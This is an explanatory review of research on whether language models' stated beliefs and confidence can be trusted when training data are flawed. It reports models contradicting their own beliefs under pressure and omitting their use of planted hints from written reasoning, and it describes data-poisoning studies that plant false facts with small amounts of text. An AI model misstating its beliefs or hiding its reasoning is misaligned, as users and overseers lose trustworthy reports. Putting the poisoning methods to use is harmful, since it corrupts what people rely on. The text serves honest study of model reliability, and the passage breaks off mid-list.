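# Whether an AI system's reports of its beliefs and confidence can be trusted when its training data were flawed

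## What is being reported, and what a known flaw puts in doubt

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes text, including answers to questions. Its answers to questions about itself, such as what it believes, how sure it is or what it is like, are *self-reports*. People rely on self-reports mostly when they cannot easily check the answers.

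If part of the training text is found to be wrong, the model's answers are in doubt. So is its stated confidence, because the model learned how sure to sound from the same training. If someone asks the model to review its answers and pick out the bad ones, it will use judgement that also came from that training, so we can't assume that any part of the model is unaffected.

### How text turns into answers

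Developers begin by collecting text, much of it from the internet, and cleaning it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, they filter out harmful material, delete duplicates and try to balance topics and sources. These steps don't check whether the text is accurate, and a training set can hold trillions of examples, too many for anyone to check claim by claim.

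In *pretraining*, the model receives the opening of a passage and predicts what comes next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in". A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. To write, the model picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats.

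A false sentence in the training text changes the model's parameters in the same way as a true one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that large bodies of text contain many factual errors, which a model fresh from pretraining may repeat. They call this "garbage in, garbage out". They also prove that a model would make errors even if its training text contained none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to make up at least 20% of birthdays.

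A gap in the training data tends to be noticeable because the model's answers vary. When Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. A false claim that appears plainly and often in the training data should be much harder to spot, because the model has learned one answer and will presumably give it every time.

In *post-training*, which follows pretraining, developers train the model further on example answers and reward replies that people rate highly or that a checker can verify. This removes some copied errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But raters can only mark down mistakes they recognise, and few would recognise a wrong entry in a specialist reference book. Post-training also affects tone. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so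 a model scores higher by guessing confidently than by expressing doubt. Kalai and colleagues think this is why confident errors survive. If they are right, models sound certain partly because of how people grade them.

### What counts as a model's belief

A model has a *belief* when it prefers one answer over its rivals across different wordings, tasks and uses, so one reply to one question does not establish a belief. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give the example that a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will say so, and will also direct someone travelling to the French capital to Paris. They test for belief in a similar way. They ask the model a neutral question three times, add two indirect questions if the matter is a simple yes or no, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict.

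This definition doesn't imply that the model is conscious, and plenty of philosophers define even human belief by what people are disposed to do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites Robert Stalnaker's view that people believe something when they are inclined to do what would get them what they want if it were true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) follows Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has a belief to the extent that an observer can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does.

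Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model could have beliefs even if it is trained only to predict the next word. The old objection that it can't, they say, confuses the goal of training with the means by which a system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans still track the truth at least some of the time. This argument seems right, but it doesn't show that any model does have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein call an internal state belief-like only if it is accurate on settled facts, coherent, uniform across subjects, and actually used when the model produces its output.

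A method meant to measure a model's beliefs can measure something else. One team built a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, that sorted true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, which shows that the probe was not detecting belief.

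*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a change of context easily changes what a model believes, and that describing a situation to a model can easily prompt it to play a role. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a model's belief has changed or it is playing a role.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide the best evidence that the word "belief" is worth keeping. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 different questions about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, could explain all the replies to a case. It explained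 them well for the most capable models. When estimated from some of these models' replies, the number ranked cases correctly on the remaining questions roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weak models were much less coherent.

Smolin and Wilder leave the philosophical question open and warn that the mechanisms behind these beliefs may differ from those in humans. They also found that beliefs change while a model reasons. In the two models they tested for this, about half of the variation in the stated probability for a case depended on which stretch of reasoning the model happened to write first. A self-report therefore depends on the particular run as well as on the model.

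### Three kinds of confidence

"Confidence" covers three different quantities in this literature, and they can disagree about the same answer.

*Token probability* is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model computes it in order to write, so it seems to be the most direct measure, though many commercial systems don't show it to users. But it can change with the text that comes before the answer, even when the answer stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five small open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average probability was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it.

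*Answer consistency* is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) explains the idea that similar answers suggest a reliable prediction and scattered answers suggest doubt. The three birthdays fit this idea, but a copied error does not, because ten identical answers may only mean that the model learned one wrong thing thoroughly.

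*Stated confidence* is a model's own statement of how likely its answer is to be right, such as "82%" or "I am not very sure". It is the only one of the three quantities that is a self-report, and it is the one that ordinary users see. Wang and Zhang warn that it may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's real state. It is also unclear how a model arrives at the number. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) sets out two possibilities. The number may be a readout of token probabilities, or it may come from a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question. Smolin and Wilder's results are fairly encouraging, because for the best models a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the belief that they had inferred from all the other replies.

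A model can score high on all three and still be wrong. What ties confidence to truth is *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy: of answers given at 80%, 80% are right. In symbols, for every level of confidence *q*,

P(the answer is right | the confidence is *q*) = *q*.

Researchers at the AI developer Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were in the right format. When the researchers trained models to predict whether they would know an answer, those predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task. Kalai and colleagues suggest that pretraining encourages calibration because, when simply rescaling a model's probabilities would improve its predictions, training will tend to make that easy improvement. Post-training has other goals and can undo this calibration.

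However, pretraining pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is true. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free text in their proof, so the proof doesn't cover flawed data. Where the text is wrong on some subject, a model can match it closely and still be badly overconfident about the world.

People also tend to expect too much of calibration. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) imagine a system that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. The system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

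### Three questions about a report

Someone who wonders whether to trust a model's self-reports could be asking any of these:

- Does the report match the model's internal state?
- Does the confidence match the model's accuracy?
- Does the model adjust when someone tells it about the flaw?

It is tempting to treat a good result on one as a good sign for the rest. Often it isn't.

A model can sincerely report a false belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on machine-written documents that all treated some false claim as true. One such claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. A model trained this way can use the false figure in a recipe page or in code for a smart oven. When it tells a user "450°F", the report matches the belief. Yona and colleagues call confident errors of this kind "honest mistakes". The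 model already reports its state correctly, so correcting the error takes better information about cakes rather than better self-knowledge.

A model can also misreport a belief that is true. Ren and colleagues put 30 models under pressure to misstate facts, and most contradicted the answers they gave when asked neutrally more than a third of the time. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates are probably out of date. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest about them.

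A system can likewise be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated on one topic. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a system that answers two sorts of question, the capitals of US states and citations for theorems in functional analysis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system reports 80% confidence in every answer, gets equally many questions of each sort, and answers 95% of the capitals and 65% of the citations correctly. It is right 80% of the time overall, but its confidence is 15 percentage points too high for citations. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) reports that real models appear well calibrated on average but are significantly miscalibrated in narrower settings. Research on the problem continues, and *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) adds the model's written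 reasoning to group-by-group calibration. This kind of miscalibration is the main concern with flawed training data, because a bad source usually covers a particular subject.

Calibration also does not guarantee that a model will adjust sensibly to new information. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, asked seven models how likely a patient was to have diabetes, first with some of the patient's measurements and then with the rest. Most of the models predicted the diagnosis worse with the added measurements. Across the study's experiments, well-calibrated models showed such failings too. The study tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, and Smolin and Wilder's findings suggest that newer models act on their beliefs more coherently. But information that a model's own training was faulty is a more unusual kind of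 evidence than a patient's measurements, and Slocum and colleagues' models barely changed their answers when given it.

### The handbook example

An invented case illustrates the three questions. A model answers 1,000 yes/no questions, each about whether two drugs interact dangerously, and reports 90% confidence in every answer. Of these questions, 200 concern drug pairs covered by a handbook in the training text, and a later check found 30% of the handbook's entries wrong. The model repeats the handbook on all 200, so 140 of those answers are right. It answers 720 of the other 800 questions correctly.

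These counts are enough to compare the stated 90% with the model's accuracy, for the whole set or for the handbook pairs alone. They don't show whether "90%" corresponds to anything inside the model, or what the model would say if told about the handbook. A pharmacist reading the list sees the same figure on all 1,000 answers, including the wrong answers on handbook pairs.

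## How false training data change what a model believes

The handbook in the last example contained false entries, and the model repeated them. Training data can be flawed in other ways too. A model may answer wrongly because its data omitted a fact, gave an old version of it or repeated the same lie hundreds of times, but not all of these flaws will make it give the same wrong answer each time it is asked. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a model's reports should therefore first work out what kind of error the flaw would cause.

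### Five kinds of flaw

| Flaw | Example | Effect on accuracy | Expected result of asking again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | No text gives a certain person's birthday | Errors on whatever the text leaves out | A different wrong answer |
| Outdated data | Most of the text names a chief executive who has since left | Errors on facts that have changed | Usually the same old answer |
| Wrong labels | A reference book lists a dangerous drug pair as safe | Errors on the mislabelled items, fewer if other text gives the right answer | The same wrong answer, if the errors follow a pattern |
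| Common misconceptions | Many web pages repeat a popular myth | Errors on the myth | The same wrong answer |
| Planted falsehoods | Someone writes many documents that all make one false claim | Errors on the claim, with little change in general test scores | The same wrong answer |

The last column is a prediction that gaps in the training data should produce scattered guesses and repeated falsehoods should produce consistent wrong answers. The evidence for the prediction about falsehoods is fairly good. The prediction about gaps holds only some of the time, because gaps can also produce consistent errors.

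### When gaps produce scattered guesses

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as a random seed. For example, a model asked to name the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The paper distinguishes these errors from the consistent ones that models learn from erroneous data.

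To measure scatter, they had models answer each question ten times, grouped the answers by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version this is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers that fall in group c. H is zero when all ten answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread out. Given one right and one wrong answer, the measure rated the wrong one as more scattered about 79% of the time, averaged over 30 combinations of model and task. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that confabulation was a main source of error in the models they tested, such as LLaMA 2.

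*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) called an error self-consistent only if 15 further samples all meant the same as the model's first answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that trend has continued, self-consistent errors make up a larger share of the mistakes today's best models make. Asking such a model to think again may not help, since *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) describes wrong answers that models hold with high confidence even when prompted to reassess them.

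Tan and colleagues leave the cause of the steady errors open, though they mention misconceptions in the training data as one possibility. One of their findings suggests that false text can't explain all of these errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a steady error. The two models were presumably trained on much of the same internet text, so they should share more of the mistakes found in it. This evidence is weak, because the Llama model is larger and may have learned better, but many steady errors probably have another cause.

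A model may also form a false belief when information is missing and an obvious answer seems to fit. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, asked three models questions about passages that redefine a familiar word, but left out the definition. The models often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly, and neither the repetition nor their stated confidence reliably revealed the error. The information was missing from the passage, not the training data, but a gap in the training data could plausibly have the same effect. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) offers an explanation. A model may choose an answer that the details of the question rule out if that answer appears with similar questions far more often in the training text than the correct one does. This can happen even if every sentence in the training text is true.

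This would explain why guesses about birthdays vary so much, since nothing in the text favours one wrong date over hundreds of others. Guesses can vary much less on a yes/no question. A model that had never read about a particular pair of drugs might answer "no interaction" every time because that is the usual answer.

Even an answer that a model gives consistently may not be a belief, because the model may drop it when the question changes. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) found answers that models repeated more than 80% of the time but that failed a wider check of consistency across neighbouring questions. The answers that did badly on this check tended to concern obscure facts, with a median popularity of about 4 on a ten-point scale, against about 7 for those that did well. The study attributes the fragile answers to rote memorisation. So although varying answers are a fairly good sign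 of a gap in the model's knowledge, a repeated answer is poor evidence of where it came from.

### Outdated facts

Every sentence in outdated training data may have been true when someone wrote it. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two errors that look alike to a user. In the first, the model names the person who held an office when its training data ended, but someone else has since taken over. The model learned its text correctly, and learning it better would not have prevented the error. In the second, the model names someone who had already left office by then, even though the data could have included the newer answer.

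The second error often happens in models that have learned both answers. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studies cases in which a model can produce the newer fact but gives the older one by default. The study used *activation patching*, copying internal activations from a run with a cue about time into a single layer of an ordinary run. In the most responsive layers, this flipped the outdated answer in 72% to 85% of cases. This kind of flaw is less serious than missing knowledge, because the model has already learned the right answer but gives the wrong one by default.

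### Random errors and consistent errors

Wrong labels do less harm when they are inconsistent with one another. Krestnikov (2026) tested this most directly in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in some training sets and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in others.

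Krestnikov then asked how much of the model's probability went to the correct solution, compared with every wrong solution that the error generator could have written:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)).

A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors in that text were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, and slightly closer to 50% after Krestnikov adjusted for differences in length. These models showed no preference for the truth. Later runs with up to 3 billion parameters gave similar results, with scores of 54.5% to 56.8% for random errors and about 50% for consistent ones.

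The sum in the denominator matters because comparing the right answer with only one wrong answer can make a model seem to prefer truth when it has no such preference. Suppose half of the text gives the right answer and the other half gives ten different wrong answers equally often. A model that copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%, so the right answer is ten times as likely as any single wrong one. Krestnikov withdrew several earlier claims after finding that his first measure had this fault, and the remaining preference for truth is modest.

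A split among the wrong answers still helps the user, though, because a model usually gives its most probable answer, and the split makes each wrong answer less probable. When the 86-million-parameter models had to write their own solutions, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right, and those trained with a consistent false rule got 35.5%. A yes/no entry like the ones in the handbook doesn't get this benefit, because it can be wrong in only one way.

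When errors are consistent, the model's preference depends mostly on how often each rule appears in the training text. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the text followed the false rule, and in 90% of comparisons when 80% of the text did. Krestnikov cannot fully explain the one exception, a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. He makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and go through post-training.

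A common misconception is a consistent error that people spread without any plan. TruthfulQA, a 2022 test, made this problem famous by showing that models repeat common human falsehoods, and Krestnikov describes his false-rule experiment as a controlled version of it. The test is now mostly of historical interest. Post-training has reduced such errors, as Kalai and colleagues note, and *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), which examines TruthfulQA among other tests, shows that the official answers go out of date, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer.

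### Overwriting a fact the model already knows

Krestnikov trained models from scratch. A more worrying case is a model that has already learned the right answer and is then trained on a wrong one. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied this case during *continual pretraining*, the further training developers use to update a model.

The researchers paired the true answers to 52 well-established facts with plausible false ones. The false answers gave the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal, Marseille instead of Paris as the capital of France, and 78 instead of 79 as the atomic number of gold. The researchers wrote up each version in several styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on these texts, varying the share of false items from 10% to 100%.

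Their measure of belief compares the two answers directly. For a question x with true answer y⁺ and false answer y⁻, it is

ΔLL = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x).

If a model gives Paris a probability of 0.6 and Marseille 0.2, for instance, ΔLL is log 3, or about 1.1. ΔLL is positive when the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one, and negative when the reverse holds. Churina and colleagues also sorted the models' written answers into true, false and undecided, counting an answer as undecided if it matched neither option or showed no clear preference.

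| False share of the added text | Answers that gave the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Above 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model |

As the share of false training data rose, undecided answers mostly stayed between 25% and 35%, so the models replaced true answers with false ones without becoming noticeably more hesitant. This is the best evidence here that repeated falsehoods produce definite errors, although Churina and colleagues measured it by asking each question in ten formats rather than by repeating one question many times.

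The results also look a lot like copying. When 10% of the training text was false, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 8% false answers, 64% true and 28% undecided. Excluding the undecided answers, 11% were false, close to the share in the text. That fits Krestnikov's finding that frequency determines which of several consistent rival claims a model adopts.

The added text contained only true and false versions of these facts, so "10%" in the table means that one in ten statements about them was false. In ordinary pretraining text, statements about any one fact are a tiny fraction of the whole, so a very small amount of false text could supply most of what a model reads about it. The table therefore does not show that a model can safely absorb 10% false text, or that an attacker must corrupt half the internet.

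A model's beliefs changed abruptly, with its preference staying level for a long stretch of training and then flipping within a short one. With entirely false text, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 of roughly 12,000 training steps. Periodic checks may therefore give little warning, because a model can look unaffected just before the flip. Churina and colleagues also found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, contrary to what one might expect.

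To find where the change happened, they measured the model's preference at each of its layers, the successive stages of computation between question and answer. When at least half of the text was false, the damage was concentrated in the late layers. On the cheetah question, one 36-layer model leaned towards "cheetah" until around layer 26, then shifted sharply to "tiger".

Churina and colleagues next used activation patching to copy activations from the clean model into the corrupted one. This restored the preference for the true answer for up to 56.8% of the false beliefs, and the strongest false beliefs were the hardest to correct. Patching doesn't show that the corrupted model still contained the correct information, because the inserted activations came from the clean model, which had the right answer. The experiments on outdated facts are more convincing evidence that a model can retain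 correct information, since the newer fact could be recovered from the model itself.

The false beliefs reached beyond the training sentences. When asked to explain their answers, early corrupted models gave coherent but false explanations, such as that helium has atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons". The effect was weaker in Russian, where the models gave more undecided answers and fewer false ones. With longer training, the explanations broke down into repetition and scores on a test of commonsense reasoning fell sharply, despite the abstract's statement that overall performance did not degrade. Some of the later results may therefore reflect general damage as well as changed beliefs. Scores on TruthfulQA mostly held steady, so a general test of truthfulness would not have revealed the problem.

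Larger current models may resist this treatment better or worse, and nobody trains a commercial model on 52 facts alone. But changing a belief by repetition also works with more natural text. Slocum and colleagues planted their false baking temperature this way, using a technique called synthetic document finetuning.

### How little false text is enough

Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) added medical misinformation to a large training set. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, puts the rise in harmful answers at 4.8% on prompts designed to provoke them. The usual benchmarks did not distinguish the corrupted models from clean ones.

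This seems to conflict with *Layer of Truth*, where a false share 10,000 times larger changed few answers, but the two percentages have different denominators. Alber and colleagues' figure is a share of all the training text, and 0.001% of a trillion-token training set would still be 10 million tokens. If all those tokens concerned a few medical topics, there could easily be more false text than accurate text on some of them.

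The balance between true and false statements about the same thing seems to matter most. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on text containing 465 true statements about the capital of each target country. When they added 500 false ones, two small Qwen models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. When they added 1,000, both models favoured the false capital in every case. Both amounts were large, making up about a fifth and a third of the text.

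A second experiment used far less false text. It drew on Facebook posts from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, police had taken some kind of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu further trained a small model on text that included 100 passages based on the posts, which made up 1.76% of the tokens, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

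After training on the false posts, the model claimed in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arrests for arson. It did so in 3 of 36 answers after training on corrected versions of the posts, and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the questions did not mention arson. In a single run with 25 false passages, 6 of 12 answers contained the claim, compared with 1 of 12 in each comparison run. One run can't show how the effect grows with the amount of false text, but it suggests that a few dozen passages can be enough to make a model repeat a false claim when it has little other information on the subject.

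Those answers complicate the rule about steady errors, because the model kept repeating the story of arson arrests but gave the number 183 in only 7 of the 15 false answers. Others gave 133, 18 or 13. Someone who compared only the numbers might mistake them for guesses and suspect a gap, when the cause was a repeated falsehood. In a follow-up, passages that gave the correct count of 24 but described it as "arrests for arson" still produced the false story in 58% of answers. So a consistency test has to compare the claims in the answers as well as the figures. Even then, a model may answer a direct question correctly while the false training still affects its decisions.

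General test scores give little sign of the false training data here too. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a model trained on false capitals scored only 0.31 percentage points below one trained on true capitals, a difference that could easily be chance. Both scored over 4 points below the original model because of the extra training itself.

The handbook's share of the training data therefore matters less than what else the data included about the same drugs. Many textbooks and leaflets describe a well-known interaction, and they can outweigh one wrong entry. For a rarely prescribed pair, the handbook may have been the only source.

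## Does the report describe the model's own state?

When a model reports that it is 90% sure two drugs interact, the number may reflect something inside the model, or it may only be the sort of number people write after such an answer.

Models can learn to talk about their own beliefs and confidence from the large amount of text in which people describe their thoughts, doubts and reasons. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that such text gives models "a playbook for acting like introspective agents", whether or not they are.

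A report can be true even if the model has no access to what it reports. For example, a model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to, without having inspected its own design. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that one model's description of how it had produced a piece of "creative" writing isn't introspection either.

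Models also give poor accounts of their reasons. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints, but this appeared in their written reasoning in only a minority of cases. So asking a model why it believes something is a poor way to find out whether the belief came from a bad source.

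*Introspection* means reporting on one's own internal state by accessing it directly, rather than inferring it from information anyone could read. If a model's stated confidence involves introspection, it should depend on some internal state the model was in when it answered.

### Where stated confidence comes from

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace a model's stated confidence back to its training text. They worked mainly with OLMo models, whose developers publish the training data. They had a model answer a question and then asked it for the probability that its answer was correct. Next they searched the training data for ten passages that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply.

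To estimate how much a passage had influenced the confidence, they compared gradients. A gradient shows how training on a piece of text would change the model. If training on the passage would change the model in much the same way as training on its confidence statement, the passage probably helped to produce that statement. The influence of a passage d on a confidence statement c is

ψ(d | c) = (g_d · g_c) / (‖g_d‖ ‖g_c‖),

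where g_d is the gradient for the passage and g_c is the gradient for the whole exchange that ends in the confidence statement. The result is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

For each question, Xia and colleagues compared 100 pairs of passages, each with one passage about the subject and one about confidence. They divided the number of pairs in which the subject passage had more influence by the number in which the confidence passage did.

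| Model | Ratio | Share of pairs won by the subject passage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% |

In OLMo2-13B, text merely about confidence influenced the model's stated confidence more than text about the subject did in over half of cases. Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

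That may be right, but this is fairly weak evidence for it. None of the three models is far from an even split. In OLMo2-13B, the ten subject passages had a higher average influence than the ten confidence passages, which counts against the claim. The search also relied on matching words, so it would have missed passages that made the same point in different terms.

The ratios hardly changed (from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B) when Xia and colleagues left the stated confidence out of the calculation. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the method measures what influenced the exchange as a whole and provides little evidence about the stated confidence itself.

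*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a paper from a team at Google DeepMind, instead examines the model's internal activations to test whether a model works out its confidence only when someone asks for it or already has it by the time it finishes answering. A language model processes text in order, so its activations just after the answer cannot depend on anything that comes later. If those activations already determine the stated confidence, the model had worked it out by the time it finished answering.

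Most of the experiments used the open model Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. In one, the team copied the activations from just after an answer the model had given low confidence to the same place after an answer it had given high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two answers with similar ratings disturbed the model somewhat but didn't consistently raise or lower its stated confidence.

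The team then cut connections inside the model to block its access to certain positions in the text while it stated its confidence. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant position. Blocking the position just after the answer changed up to 21%. The model therefore seems to store an assessment as it finishes answering and retrieve it later, although the team thinks other routes may also contribute. They found a similar pattern in two other open models, one of which reasons at length before it answers.

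Token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in the model's stated confidence, while the stored state explained 38%. The team took the difference as a sign that the model makes a richer assessment of its answer than token probabilities capture.

Kumaran, who also worked on the DeepMind study, gives a less flattering interpretation in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026). Kumaran had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to commit to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or to withdraw it and say "I don't know". The models did not know about this choice when they stated their confidence.

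Kumaran compared how well the model's stated confidence predicted whether an answer was right and whether the model would commit to it. The measure was AUROC, which for correctness is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For commitment, it compares committed answers with withdrawn ones in the same way. Guessing scores 0.5. On average, stated confidence scored 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness. Token probabilities showed no such gap.

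A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were an honest but noisy estimate of correctness. If the model withdrew every answer whose confidence fell below some threshold, confidence would predict the model's decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, because the model based the decision on it.

To test the innocent explanation, Kumaran removed from the stated confidence everything it shared with token probabilities, which predicted correctness better in the four models that answered without reasoning first. If the explanation were right, only noise should have remained. But what remained still predicted whether the model would commit, with a median AUROC of 0.64, though it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing, at 0.49.

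Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after its answer, before the model was given the choice to commit or withdraw. The probes predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66.

Every model withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, so a model's willingness to commit to an answer still carries some information about whether the answer is correct. In models that reasoned before answering, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of seven comparisons. But token probabilities are a poor measure of these models' uncertainty, because much of it lies in the reasoning rather than the final answer.

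Both DeepMind studies concluded that the model's stated confidence reflects a real state that exists before anyone asks about confidence, but they differ on what that state represents. Token probabilities explain only part of the stated confidence. The earlier study attributed the rest to a richer assessment of the answer, while the later one found that the rest had almost nothing to do with whether the answer was right. The later interpretation seems better supported because Kumaran tested this unexplained part directly against the correct answers.

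Xia and colleagues' results don't conflict with either DeepMind study. They asked which training text had taught a model to state its confidence, while the DeepMind team studied what happens when it does. Training on people's talk about confidence could well produce a stored state like the one the DeepMind team found. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) reached a compatible result in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*. They trained models to predict their own accuracy, but outside the training topics the predictions followed the consistency of the models' answers instead.

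This is mostly bad news for someone worried about flawed training data, because a model that has thoroughly learned a false handbook entry will presumably keep asserting it when challenged.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Stated confidence is only one kind of self-report. A more general test of introspection is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same information.

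According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Binder and colleagues finetuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model was still more accurate than the second at predicting the first model's behaviour, which suggests that it used information that its behaviour did not reveal.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and found that each model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. The paper also criticises Binder and colleagues' comparison because two models can differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, which could give the first model an advantage without any introspection.

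More recent evidence favours Binder and colleagues. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models without finetuning them for the task. In one test, a model had to predict a particular word, such as the fifth, of a reply it had not yet written. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

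*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that the models in Binder and colleagues' experiment might have predicted their own behavior by working out what they would say and reporting the result. A model that does this has access that outsiders lack, but it need not be monitoring itself. This kind of self-prediction would also not help find errors, because the model would reproduce its false beliefs along with its true ones.

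One result from Naphade and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas and asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions matched its eventual choices more closely than its quick answers did. The predictions therefore seem to reflect some information about how reasoning changes the model's choices, although the model could have learned from text how careful thought usually changes people's minds.

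In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computing. They had models reason about their own *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition while failing this one.

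### Injecting a thought

Self-prediction tests compare a model's report with its behaviour. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, instead created a known internal state and compared the report with that. The basic version of this method, called *concept injection*, has four steps.

1. The researcher records a model's activations while it reads text in capital letters, and subtracts its activations on a control text. The difference represents the concept "all caps".
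2. The researcher tells the model that someone may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asks whether it notices one and what it is about.
3. In some trials the researcher adds the recorded pattern to the model's activations at one layer. In control trials, nothing is added.
4. The researcher checks whether the model reports a thought only in the trials with an injection, and whether it names the right concept.

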